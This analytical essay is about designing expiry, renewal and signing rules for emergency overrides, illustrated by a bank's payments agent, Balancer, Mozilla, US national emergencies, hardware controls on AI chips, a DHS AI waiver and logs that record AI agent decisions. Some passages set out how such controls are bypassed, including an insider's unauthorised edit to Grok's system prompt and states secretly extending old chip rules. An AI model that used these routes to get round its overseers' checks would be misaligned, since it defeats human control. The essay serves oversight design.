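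Some older pools had the flaw but had not yet been robbed. Because these pools could not be paused, defenders had to move the funds out before an attacker did. *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, describes how Balancer worked with the security firm Certora to move about $4.1 million.

Attackers had already exploited a different flaw in Balancer in August 2023, after the team publicly warned of it. Balancer said it could not pause the affected pools, according to The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability*. BIP-585 argues that a pause could have prevented all the losses, and this was a main reason for the four-year window. But the longer window applied only to new pools, because the existing ones had their dates fixed in code.

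The four-year length of the window is also a guess. Brener and colleagues say the flaw first appeared in this type of pool on 20 September 2021, so a four-year window that opened that day would have closed about six weeks before the attack. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* gives the same four-year maximum for the newer version of the exchange.

At Balancer, the power to make emergency rules expired, and nobody could restore it. If the bank's fraud override lapses too early, the signers can sign another one, so the gap lasts only until they react. The Balancer case is therefore a strong argument against letting the power to tighten rules expire for good, but a much weaker one against letting each override expire.

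Each Balancer pause also expires, which is closer to the bank's situation. According to BIP-585, if keyholders pause a version 6 pool on 1 February 2028 and nobody lifts the pause, trading resumes after six months. Keyholders can restart the six months only until the four-year window closes on 26 February. When the pause ends, the pool would reopen with its flaw intact, and nobody could pause it again. This is tolerable only because depositors would have had six months to withdraw their money.

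A permanent power to pause carries its own risk. BIP-585 warns that someone could coerce Balancer's decision-makers into pausing the pools and revoking everyone's right to restart them. Depositors could still withdraw, so the exchange would lose trading business, but its users would keep their money. That seems a smaller risk than further losses like those in November 2025.

### An expiry nobody intended

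Balancer's designers intended the window to close, whereas Mozilla accidentally disabled most add-ons in its Firefox browser in May 2019 by letting a certificate expire.

Add-ons are small programs, such as ad blockers, that users install in the browser. Firefox accepts them only if they have a valid signature, and nearly all the signatures depended on one intermediate certificate, which links the key used for everyday signing to Mozilla's root key. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that this certificate expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, so they stopped working at different times for different users. There was no attack, and the expiry did not make the add-ons less safe.

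Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla's staff knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate. But the teams that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored certificate dates. After an earlier incident, developers had switched off the date check for the certificates of individual add-ons, but not for the intermediate certificate. The testers did not know they needed to test with a future date.

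To make existing signatures verify again, Mozilla needed a new certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. The root key was in a secure device that Mozilla kept offline, so an engineer had to drive to it. Engineers then issued the wrong certificate a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began distributing the fix in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

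Meanwhile, Mozilla sent out a quick change to stop browsers from rechecking add-ons. In effect, it switched the fallback state from stopping to carrying on during the outage. This helped because the daily checks were spread out, so many browsers had not yet reached theirs. But a bank's enforcement points would all change state at the same second if their clocks are correct.

Rushing the repair caused further problems. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) lists eight versions of the repair and six new browser releases over the following weeks, some to correct faults in earlier fixes. The fastest way to deliver the repair was through a system for running experiments, which worked only for users who shared usage data. As a result, Mozilla collected data it did not want and had to delete it.

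An expiring emergency rule can cause the same kind of failure as an expiring certificate if the enforcement point stops when the date passes. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on some test machines to future times. Before signing the fraud override, the bank could start a spare enforcement point with its clock set to 10:01 on Tuesday and run recent payments through it, so the signers can see what expiry will do. The bank should also make sure renewing an override never requires the root key.

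### Dates and conditions

A machine can easily check a fixed date, but the danger may remain when that date arrives. When Balancer's six months ended, no one had shown that the pools were safe. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend conditional sunsets, under which the power to pause ends only after the protocol reaches a stated security milestone. Their examples are formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and a long bug bounty in which no one finds a critical bug.

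Milestones like these probably would not have saved Balancer. According to Brener and colleagues, four independent firms had reviewed parts of the code. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes a related rounding problem that was reported in 2021 with its severity marked as undetermined. Under a rule that requires "no critical findings" before the power to pause expires, that label would not have kept the power in place, although a cautious reader might have thought it should.

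The code also had a comment beside the rounding step warning that the step could cause errors if developers replaced a particular function. They did so in the new pools, and a later version of the comment omitted the warning. OpenZeppelin had audited pools that used the original function, so a milestone based on that audit would have been correct when recorded but out of date a few months later.

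*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation handles changes of this kind under DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If only its environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and requalify whatever the change affected. Even a one-line edit triggers requalification if it alters how the tool's output supports the safety case.

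Such a rule would have made the version of the function in Balancer's new pools a reason to reopen the earlier review. At the bank, an override would expire when someone retrained the fraud model or changed the base policy that the override modifies.

Zietsman proposes something similar for the documents that govern AI systems. Each document would state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them happens, and who has to start the review. He presents the parallel with DO-330 as an analogy. In practice, aviation has certification authorities and independent reviewers, while a bank that signs an override at night has only a few tired staff to check it.

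The main objection to conditions is that somebody has to judge whether they are met. If the fraud override ends "when the fraud has stopped" and nobody checks, neglect keeps it in force indefinitely, which expiry was supposed to prevent. The officer who judges also has a reason to keep the override, since they will be blamed if they lift it and the fraud returns, but probably not if they leave it in place another week. Elem and Talmon note that constitutional theorists have the same disagreement about how emergencies begin, with some relying on a measurable threshold and others on an institution's decision.

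In some cases, an override can end when a measurable condition is met. An override that covers for a broken fraud model could end once the model has produced normal scores for two hours, which a machine can check. Fraud is harder to measure. If the override ends after a day without attempted thefts, thieves can end it by waiting a day. The override also affects the measurement, because a limit of 200 may drive thieves away while it lasts and make the emergency look finished. Anyone who can alter the figures can also end the override without a key.

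DO-330 still requires judgement, but under it an approval lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it. An override that loosens a control should also lapse by default. The bank could let the agent send payments without scores for 24 hours or until the model has worked for two hours, whichever comes first, so that the exception ends even if nobody acts.

The team behind StakeWise, a protocol whose tokens were among those stolen from Balancer, started a vote on giving up an emergency power after it was used. Elem and Talmon describe how the protocol's seven-member emergency group destroyed tokens in the thief's account and reissued them to an address the protocol controlled, recovering $20.7 million. If the vote passes, users will no longer have to trust the group with this power, but StakeWise may have no remedy for the next theft.

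For a tightening override, the bank can keep the fixed expiry date but change the limit that applies afterwards. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the limit for recent payees could rise from 200 to 500 instead of 2,000, while an alarm alerts the signers. If the fraud is still going on, each fraudulent payment can take at most 500, a quarter of what the base policy would allow. The 500 limit might stay in place if nobody answers the alarm, but customers whose payments it blocks will complain, whereas nobody had reason to complain about Ronin's unused permission.

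## Renewal, and how temporary rules become permanent

An expiry date limits how long an emergency override lasts only if renewal can fail. If the signers renew a one-month override every time it expires, it is in effect a permanent rule.

### How renewal multiplies duration

Suppose the bank signs an override for 30 days at a time, and at the end of each term the signers renew it with probability r. The first term always runs, the second runs with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. The expected duration in days is therefore

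30 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 30 ÷ (1 − r).

| Chance of each renewal | Expected duration | Chance that the override is still in force after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 days | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 150 days | 7% |
| 0.95 | 600 days | 54% |
| 0.99 | 3,000 days | 89% |

Nobody at the bank would notice r rising from 0.95 to 0.99, but with monthly terms the rise adds more than six years to the override's expected duration. Shorter terms help only while signers actually consider each renewal. At r = 0.95, switching from monthly to ten-day terms cuts the expected duration from 600 days to 200. But signers who must decide three times as often may stop thinking about the decision. If r then rises to 0.99, the override lasts 1,000 days on average, longer than it did with monthly terms at r = 0.95.

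The formula assumes that r stays constant. But r may well rise as an override ages, because staff build routines around the override and each renewal makes the next one look normal.

### A renewal scheme for AI chips

The most developed renewal scheme is a proposal for AI chips, not a deployed system. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine chips with an added processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. A chip might, for example, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The basic version works like this:

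- The approvers are a few major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each chip during assembly. All of them must sign new rules.
- Each version of the rules has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months. Early versions might last only a month, so that everyone has to install corrections quickly.
- A majority of approvers can extend the current version.
- If neither new rules nor an extension arrives in time, the chip locks down or falls back to a restrictive minimum.

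Unanimity stops one group of states from writing rules against another, but it also lets the approver with the highest tolerance for risk decide how strict the rules are. The alternative is a vote in which k of n votes are enough. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block a change on their own, which would turn them back into approvers with a veto. (They put the number needed at n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three cannot stop it, but a state with four can.)

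With three approvers, A, B and C, the scheme can fail in several ways. If extensions also need all three signatures, A can refuse to sign anything until B and C grant it a concession. This threat is weak if a lapse would lock A's own chips too. But if A has found a way around the mechanism, a lapse would shut down only its rivals' chips.

Majority extension removes that threat, because B and C can extend the existing rules without A. They still need A's signature to improve them. If A has found a flaw in version 4, it can refuse to sign version 5, and B and C remain bound by rules that A can evade. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might make the agreement unacceptable to many important states.

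A majority of three is two, so B and C can also collude. If both withhold their signatures, A cannot extend the rules alone, and they can make demands of it. Letting any single approver extend the rules would protect A but make cheating easier. Suppose all three sign a stricter version 5 after new evidence of danger, but A then secretly signs an extension of version 4 and keeps using it in some of its data centres. Rollback protection does not help, because the chips there never installed version 5 and cannot detect that it exists.

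If e of n approvers must sign an extension, any e of them can secretly extend old rules, and any n − e + 1 can block an extension. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier:

| Signatures needed to extend, out of 3 | Approvers needed to extend old rules secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

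More approvers would make both abuses harder. With seven approvers and a majority rule, each abuse would require four states, but all seven would then have to agree on every new rule.

Aarne and Petrie suggest some technical remedies for double signing. Chips could report which version they are running, in a way other states can verify. This would catch a chip that others can query, but A could claim that a shipment went missing and install those chips in a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's private key could sit inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A would presumably keep its processor on its own territory and have years to attack it. B and C would also need to know that A had not copied the key before putting it in the processor.

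The restrictive minimum makes a lapse less harmful, which weakens any threat to cause one. During a lapse, small groups of chips could still run anything, and approved models might keep working. If the minimum covered most ordinary uses, the scheme might not need extensions at all. But Aarne and Petrie expect the minimum to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept exclusion from advanced AI research indefinitely. They also mention the opposite view, that a veto is desirable because AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major party.

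The number of signatures a bank should require to renew an override depends on what the override does. For the chips, extending old rules is easier than adopting new ones because a lapse is the main danger. An override that tightens the bank's base policy, such as the lower limit during a fraud wave, should be easy to extend for the same reason. One that loosens the policy should be easy to block at renewal, since letting it lapse usually causes only delay. Double signing is less of a problem for the bank, because every enforcement point can check a single signed release list to see which version is current.

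### Fifty years of annual renewal

US emergency law offers decades of evidence on how renewal works. As Little recounts on History.com, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended those four and, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, made new emergencies lapse after a year by default. The president must publish a notice of renewal to prevent a lapse.

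The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, and the status of six more is unclear because the list records no renewal for them. Presidents or Congress had ended 33, and only five had lapsed. In January 2019, Fortune (2019) reported 31 in effect. The number in force has probably risen since June 2026, because President Trump declared another emergency on 27 August over the security of the power grid.

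The five emergencies that lapsed include the 2009 swine flu emergency and two that President Trump declared in 2020. Another, over Russian uranium, lapsed only after a new emergency had replaced it. Some of the 33 emergencies that were deliberately ended were also replaced. For example, the 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons ended in 1994, when President Clinton declared a broader one, still in force, over weapons of mass destruction.

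These figures give a rough value for r. The list shows only the latest renewal of each emergency, but the law requires one every year, so the total can be found by counting the anniversaries each emergency has survived. Excluding the six unclear cases, presidents have renewed emergencies about 800 times and let them lapse five times. If emergencies could end only by lapsing, r would be about 0.994 a year and the average emergency would last about 160 years. Including the deliberate endings reduces the average to about 22 years. Automatic expiry, the default that Congress wrote into the Act, therefore accounts for very few of the endings.

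The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) renewed it on 3 November for a 48th year. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still implementing agreements they made in January 1981. Those agreements date from the end of the hostage crisis, so the emergency continues partly because the settlement of that crisis is unfinished.

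A separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, did lapse for two months. According to the Brennan Center's list, it was renewed for one year on 13 January 2017, and the next notice did not appear until 12 March 2018. That notice nevertheless continued the emergency, which the list still counts as in force. An enforcement point would have stopped applying the rule in January 2018. It should also treat a signature that arrives in March as a new override requiring full approval, because otherwise missing the deadline has no consequences for the signers.

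### Why renewals seldom fail

In the United States, the president both declares and renews emergencies. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* explains that Congress can vote to end an emergency by a simple majority, but the president can veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The list shows that Congress has ended only the COVID-19 emergency. The equivalent in the chip scheme would be a rule that one signer can extend unless a very large majority blocks the extension.

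The law also sets no standard for refusing a renewal. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out that no US law defines an emergency. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive. Congress is meant to take up each emergency every six months, but Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* notes that earlier reports found no evidence that it had done so properly.

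Other rules can come to depend on an emergency, which makes it harder to end. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws may be valid only while the declaration stands, so ending the emergency means replacing those laws first. The US emergency over Iraq may show the same effect. President Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and presidents have kept renewing it.

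Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, described how temporary rules became permanent in the financial sanctions that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Truthout quotes her as writing that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She added that nobody had written those powers with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind. Renewal kept the authority in force while presidents found new uses for it.

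A bank can prevent some of this when it designs its file formats. A renewal file should be able to change only the expiry date, so anyone who wants a wider scope has to propose a new override. The bank should also forbid permanent rules that refer to a temporary one. If a supervisor's approval is unnecessary under the base policy "while the outage override is active", staff who rely on that exception will want the override to continue after the outage.

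### Making renewal harder

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that extending a state of emergency should require a larger majority over time. A simple majority of the legislature could keep it in force for about two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

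With five signers, the bank could require three signatures for a new override, four for its first renewal and all five after that. Suppose each signer independently agrees to a renewal with probability 0.80. The first renewal then succeeds with probability 0.737 and each later one with probability 0.328, so the expected duration is

30 × (1 + 0.737 ÷ (1 − 0.328)) ≈ 63 days.

The table compares this with a constant requirement and with a cap on total duration:

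| Rule for renewals | Each signer agrees with probability 0.80 | Each signer agrees with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five every time | 518 days | 71 years |
| Four of five, then all five | 63 days | 160 days |
| Three of five, with a cap of 180 days | 156 days | 179 days |

The rising requirement has such a large effect in the table only because the signers are assumed to decide independently. If all five always agreed, each renewal would succeed with probability 0.80 whether it took three signatures or five, and the override would last 150 days on average under either rule. Signers who read the same report and discuss it in the same meeting are probably closer to always agreeing than to deciding independently.

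Rising requirements also eventually let a single signer who is ill, stubborn or looking for a favour end an override that the other four consider necessary. With the fraud override, a thief could restore the higher limit by keeping one signer from signing. The bank should therefore use this method only for overrides that loosen the base policy.

Another remedy is to have renewal decided by people other than those who declared the emergency. Those who declared it may not want to admit that it is over or was never serious, and they may benefit from it. Goitein (2025) warns in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that leaders who want to rule by decree may be tempted to exploit crises or even invent them. A bank's motives are usually more ordinary, but a payments team that has worked for a month without supervisors' queries may be reluctant to have them back.

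Proposed US reforms would give Congress this role. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes bills under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to start limiting these powers, and EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises his proposals as short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges. The important change under a 30-day limit is that an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas at present it continues.

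Having a separate body decide on renewals does not guarantee that a temporary rule will end. Israel's parliament votes on renewing the country's state of emergency, and the emergency has continued. At the bank, a risk committee could decide on renewals, but it would probably rely on the payments team for its information. The committee should at least receive a list of the decisions that the override has changed, taken directly from the enforcement point's records.

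The bank could also require fresh evidence for each renewal. The enforcement point can check that a renewal file comes with an evidence report from the current term and that the report differs from last month's, but it cannot assess the report's quality. A specific question, such as "Is the fraud model producing scores again?", helps more than a general one. The answer to "Does the situation remain serious?" will nearly always be yes, and the sentence on Iran would pass almost any test that general.

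Evidence is harder to collect when the override suppresses what the signers want to measure. The bank could exempt a random 1% of payments to recent payees from the lower limit. If that gives 500 payments a day, and one in 100 would be fraudulent without the override, the bank should find about five frauds a day. The chance of finding none on a given day would be below 1%. The bank would have to repay victims up to 2,000 each. A day without fraud would also be weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because thieves who have gone elsewhere may not return when only 1% of payments are exempt.

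A cap on total duration is the simplest remedy for a machine to enforce. If the base policy allows an override at most six terms of 30 days, the enforcement point rejects the sixth renewal however many people have signed it. But the signers can get around the cap by issuing the same rule under another name.

US tariffs are a recent example. After the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, his administration turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for 150 days in an international financial emergency. When the 150 days ran out, Trump announced tariffs under Section 301 of the same Act, which is aimed at countries that use forced labour (Richardson, 2026, *July 26, 2026*). The new tariffs covered more than 60 countries and 99.4% of US trade. A senior official denied that the administration was trying to recreate the earlier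 system. Richardson quotes Barry Appleton, a law professor, who said Section 301 allowed a permanent tariff without going to Congress.

The cap should therefore apply to what an override does, whatever its name or stated reason. Before loading a new override, the enforcement point could run it and the expired one on last month's payments. If the expired override also changes more than half of the decisions that the new one changes, the new one's duration would count towards the same cap. Half is arbitrary, and a determined signer could still split one rule into several, but renaming an override would no longer be enough to avoid the cap.

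### When the rule is still needed

A rule that has been renewed many times may still be necessary. PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026) reported that the United States was enforcing a military blockade of Iran in November 2026, so the Iran emergency would be a poor example of officials forgetting about a danger that had passed. But the renewal notice does not mention the blockade. A renewal may be right for a reason that nobody wrote down, but then nobody can check later whether that reason still holds.

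Renewal rates can also be high without carelessness. Suppose half of the bank's overrides address short problems and have a 0.50 chance of renewal each month, while the other half address lasting ones and have a 0.99 chance. The average chance of renewal is about 0.75 at first. After six renewals, fewer than 2% of the short-lived overrides remain, compared with 94% of the others, and the average chance among those remaining is 0.98. An auditor who looked only at old overrides would find that the signers renewed almost all of them, even though they had judged each case the same way from the start.

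The 800 US renewals show that the annual deadline rarely ended anything by itself. They do not show that presidents were wrong 800 times, because the same effect applies to these figures. Still, a lasting need justifies having the rule but not keeping it as an emergency rule. Elizabeth Goitein, quoted in Truthout, argues that presidents receive emergency powers to cover the period until Congress has time to act, and that Congress has had plenty of time since 2001.

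One drawback of moving a rule into the base policy is that the signers no longer have to reconsider it every month. An override that people examine at each renewal may be better controlled than a permanent rule that nobody reads. But monthly review adds little once the signers always approve the renewal, and the ordinary procedure gives the bank time to test the rule and consult the people it affects.

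When an override reaches its cap, the signers should have to choose between adopting the rule permanently and letting it expire. They should start deciding a month or two before the cap, since an ordinary policy change takes time. If an override that tightened a limit expires before they decide, the bank can apply an intermediate limit in the meantime, such as 500 for recent payees.

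## Accountability of the people who sign

If three of the bank's five signers agree to raise the payments agent's limit to 20,000, the enforcement point applies the new limit. It checks their keys but cannot check whether the bank authorized them to make that decision.

The power to sign and the right to decide can each exist without the other. Suppose the board has told the signers that they may set any limit up to 5,000. A limit of 20,000 can still carry valid signatures, even though the signers had no right to approve it. Or suppose the board votes to stop the agent and the signers refuse to sign. The board doesn't hold the keys, so the agent keeps paying until somebody switches off a server or replaces the signers.

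The bank can turn part of the signers' mandate into a rule. The root signers could publish a ceiling of 5,000, and the enforcement point would reject any higher limit unless the board's keys had also signed it. But no key constrains the root signers. The bank has to control them in the ordinary way, by deciding who appoints them, who can overrule them and what they must disclose.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models must assign four separate responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The bank could divide responsibility for its overrides the same way. The payments team could own the risk, compliance staff could monitor the overrides, internal auditors could check both groups, and a board committee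 could oversee the whole arrangement. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money and information, which for the auditors would include access to the enforcement point's records.

### The Homeland Security waiver

In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its internal rules on AI. According to MeriTalk, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the new directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS".

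FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the prohibitions in the January 2025 version of the directive, which barred staff from relying on AI output alone to take law enforcement actions or deny government benefits, and from using AI for unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance. The revision kept both rules with small changes.

In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer can waive a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects that any competent officer could write a justification. The article reports no use of the waiver. According to the article, Immigration and Customs Enforcement,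 part of DHS, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

The directive requires the officer to coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. So the officer cannot permit unlawful surveillance, but can permit lawful surveillance that the department's own rule treats as improper. This gap is serious because an internal prohibition matters most where the law does not already forbid the conduct.

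Government-wide policy addresses part of the criticism. The White House budget office's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary with the reasons.

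These conditions apply to waivers of OMB's own safeguards, such as testing a system before use. They do not clearly apply when the officer waives a prohibition that exists only in the DHS directive. The directive also covers DHS's intelligence staff and national security systems, but the memo excludes national security systems and its safeguards do not bind intelligence agencies. Disclosure rules are therefore weakest in these two areas, which outsiders already know the least about.

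The yearly certification is also weaker than an expiry date, because the memo does not make a waiver lapse if the officer forgets to certify it. The officer who certifies waivers also has the power to grant them. That officer is not a neutral judge either, because the agency head chooses them and their duties include promoting the use of AI.

Signing and expiry would close some of these gaps:

| Gap | Effect of requiring signatures | Effect of an expiry date |
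|---|---|---|
| The waiver has no end | None | Closes it, unless the officer keeps renewing |
| Nobody independent reviews it | Closes it only if an independent office holds a required key | None |
| Congress and the public receive no notice | None | None |
| The justification is poor | None | The officer has to justify the waiver again |

If the privacy office held one of the required keys, the chief AI officer could not bypass it. But the head of the department might be able to appoint a more compliant privacy official. Signatures also work only where software enforces the rule. If an officer reads a face-recognition match on a screen and arrests someone on that basis alone, no enforcement point can reject the arrest.

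Officials can also escape a safeguard without a waiver by reclassifying the system. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes how Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact in 2026. The agency gave no justification in the inventory and erased its earlier entries on risk management. OMB's memo requires agencies to publish a reason for such decisions. The bank has the same weakness if it signs its rules but not its list of familiar payees.

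### A change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up alleged violence against white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts.

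xAI did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a junior employee found a way round the review or someone senior felt entitled to skip it. Those two cases need different remedies. If Grok's servers had loaded only prompts that two reviewers had signed, one employee acting alone would have failed, provided that employee could not also turn off the check. Two managers with keys could still have approved the same text.

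xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Any steps the company took after the February incident evidently did not prevent the later one.

xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read each change. This is a real improvement, since a reader can now notice a strange instruction without having to guess it from the chatbot's behaviour. But the public file shows only what xAI chose to publish. An insider who edits the prompt on the servers and leaves the GitHub copy alone would deceive every reader. To prevent that, the servers would have to refuse any prompt that does not match the published one.

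Publication also does not stop a company from approving bad instructions. xAI had to undo changes to Grok's prompt after Grok produced racist answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

### Logs that expose secret policies

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* records that DHS took a 2023 directive off its website in early 2025. The removal made the directive harder for the public to find and cite, but did not by itself repeal it.

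An append-only transparency log guards against this. It is a public list to which people can add entries, but from which nobody can delete or alter one without being detected. The simplest construction is a chain of hashes, which Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use for the records in VeriWeave Govern, their checking layer for AI agents. Each record Rᵢ gets the hash

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by Rᵢ),

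where SHA256 is a standard hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. If someone edits record 40 out of 1,000, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole store can alter a record, recompute all the later hashes, and produce a chain that looks consistent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore assume that the latest hash is protected outside the store or authenticated with a key. If the bank sends the latest hash to its regulator every evening, an administrator can't rewrite yesterday's records without producing a chain that conflicts with the regulator's copy.

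Checking a long hash chain means reading all of it. Public logs, such as those that record website certificates, avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash covers everything. In a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

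The bank's enforcement points could require proof that a policy is in the log before loading it. Three dishonest signers could still sign a secret policy for one payment terminal, but they would have to enter it in the log before the terminal would accept it. If they signed two different files as version 9, both would appear in the log.

The log's operator might cheat by showing one list to the terminal and another to the auditors. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses sign each root hash after checking that the new log only adds to the one they signed before. A terminal would then accept a root hash only if enough witnesses had signed it. Witnesses could also help with the international scheme for AI chips, in which one state might secretly extend old rules. An extension would work only if witnesses from other states had signed a log that contained it. However, a state whose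 signature is required could block an extension by refusing to act as a witness, which would bring back the veto that majority extension was meant to avoid.

A log records bad policies along with good ones, so somebody has to read it. At the bank, a monitor could compare each new entry with the decisions in the risk committee's minutes and raise an alarm if none matches. If the monitor runs once an hour and the agent makes 60,000 payments an hour, a secret policy that takes effect immediately could govern 60,000 payments before the first alarm. The bank could require policies that loosen the rules to spend two hours in the log before they take effect, which leaves at least an hour to respond. Policies that tighten the rules could usually apply at once. The signers should not run the monitor, because it checks their conduct.

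If the bank published its fraud override in a public log, thieves could learn that payments of up to 200 to recent payees still go through and that the old limit returns at 10:00 on Tuesday. The bank could publish only the override's hash and reveal the text later, but a thief might guess the text. If the file follows a standard form and the only unknowns are a limit from 1 to 5,000 and a period from 1 to 90 days, there are 450,000 possible files, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second. The bank can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

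Even when its text is hidden, an entry shows that the signers did something and when. Hiding the text also prevents honest readers, such as customers, from objecting to an override until it is over. A reasonable compromise is to show the full text to the regulator immediately and to everyone else some weeks after the override expires.

### Contesting a decision months later

On Monday at 15:00, the fraud override made the enforcement point refer a customer's payment of 900 to a human reviewer. Suppose the payment was the deposit on a flat, and she lost the flat because the reviewer didn't reach it until two days later. By the time she complains in March, the override has expired and the bank has changed its base policy several times. If staff test her payment against the current policy, the policy allows it without review, and they may conclude that nothing went wrong.

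VeriWeave helps the bank answer her by storing, for each decision, the rules that matched, the reasons, its assessment of the evidence, the time and a hash that identifies the set of policies in force. Staff can replay the request under the old policies, and the program returns the same decision for the same reasons if the inputs and settings are the same. For this to work, the bank must also keep inputs such as the risk score and every old policy and override, since these cannot be recovered from the hash.

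Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish this from running old inputs through the current software, which tests whether the software still works. Applying the right policy version also matters during live decisions. In their synthetic tests, which included policy changes, the full program wrongly allowed no cases, but it wrongly allowed about 6.7% of cases without the part that tracks policy versions over time.

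The program can also produce a certificate that shows which changes to a case would have led to a different decision. The customer's certificate might show that the payment would have gone out if her first payment to the landlord had been at least 30 days earlier. She could then reply that she had paid the same landlord for three years and that he had recently changed banks. The override worked as written, but the bank's record of the payee was misleading.

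Replaying a decision cannot show whether the rule behind it was sensible. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people had also judged the cases independently. The program sent 30 cases to a human reviewer that both people would have allowed, and a replay would reproduce all 30 referrals exactly.

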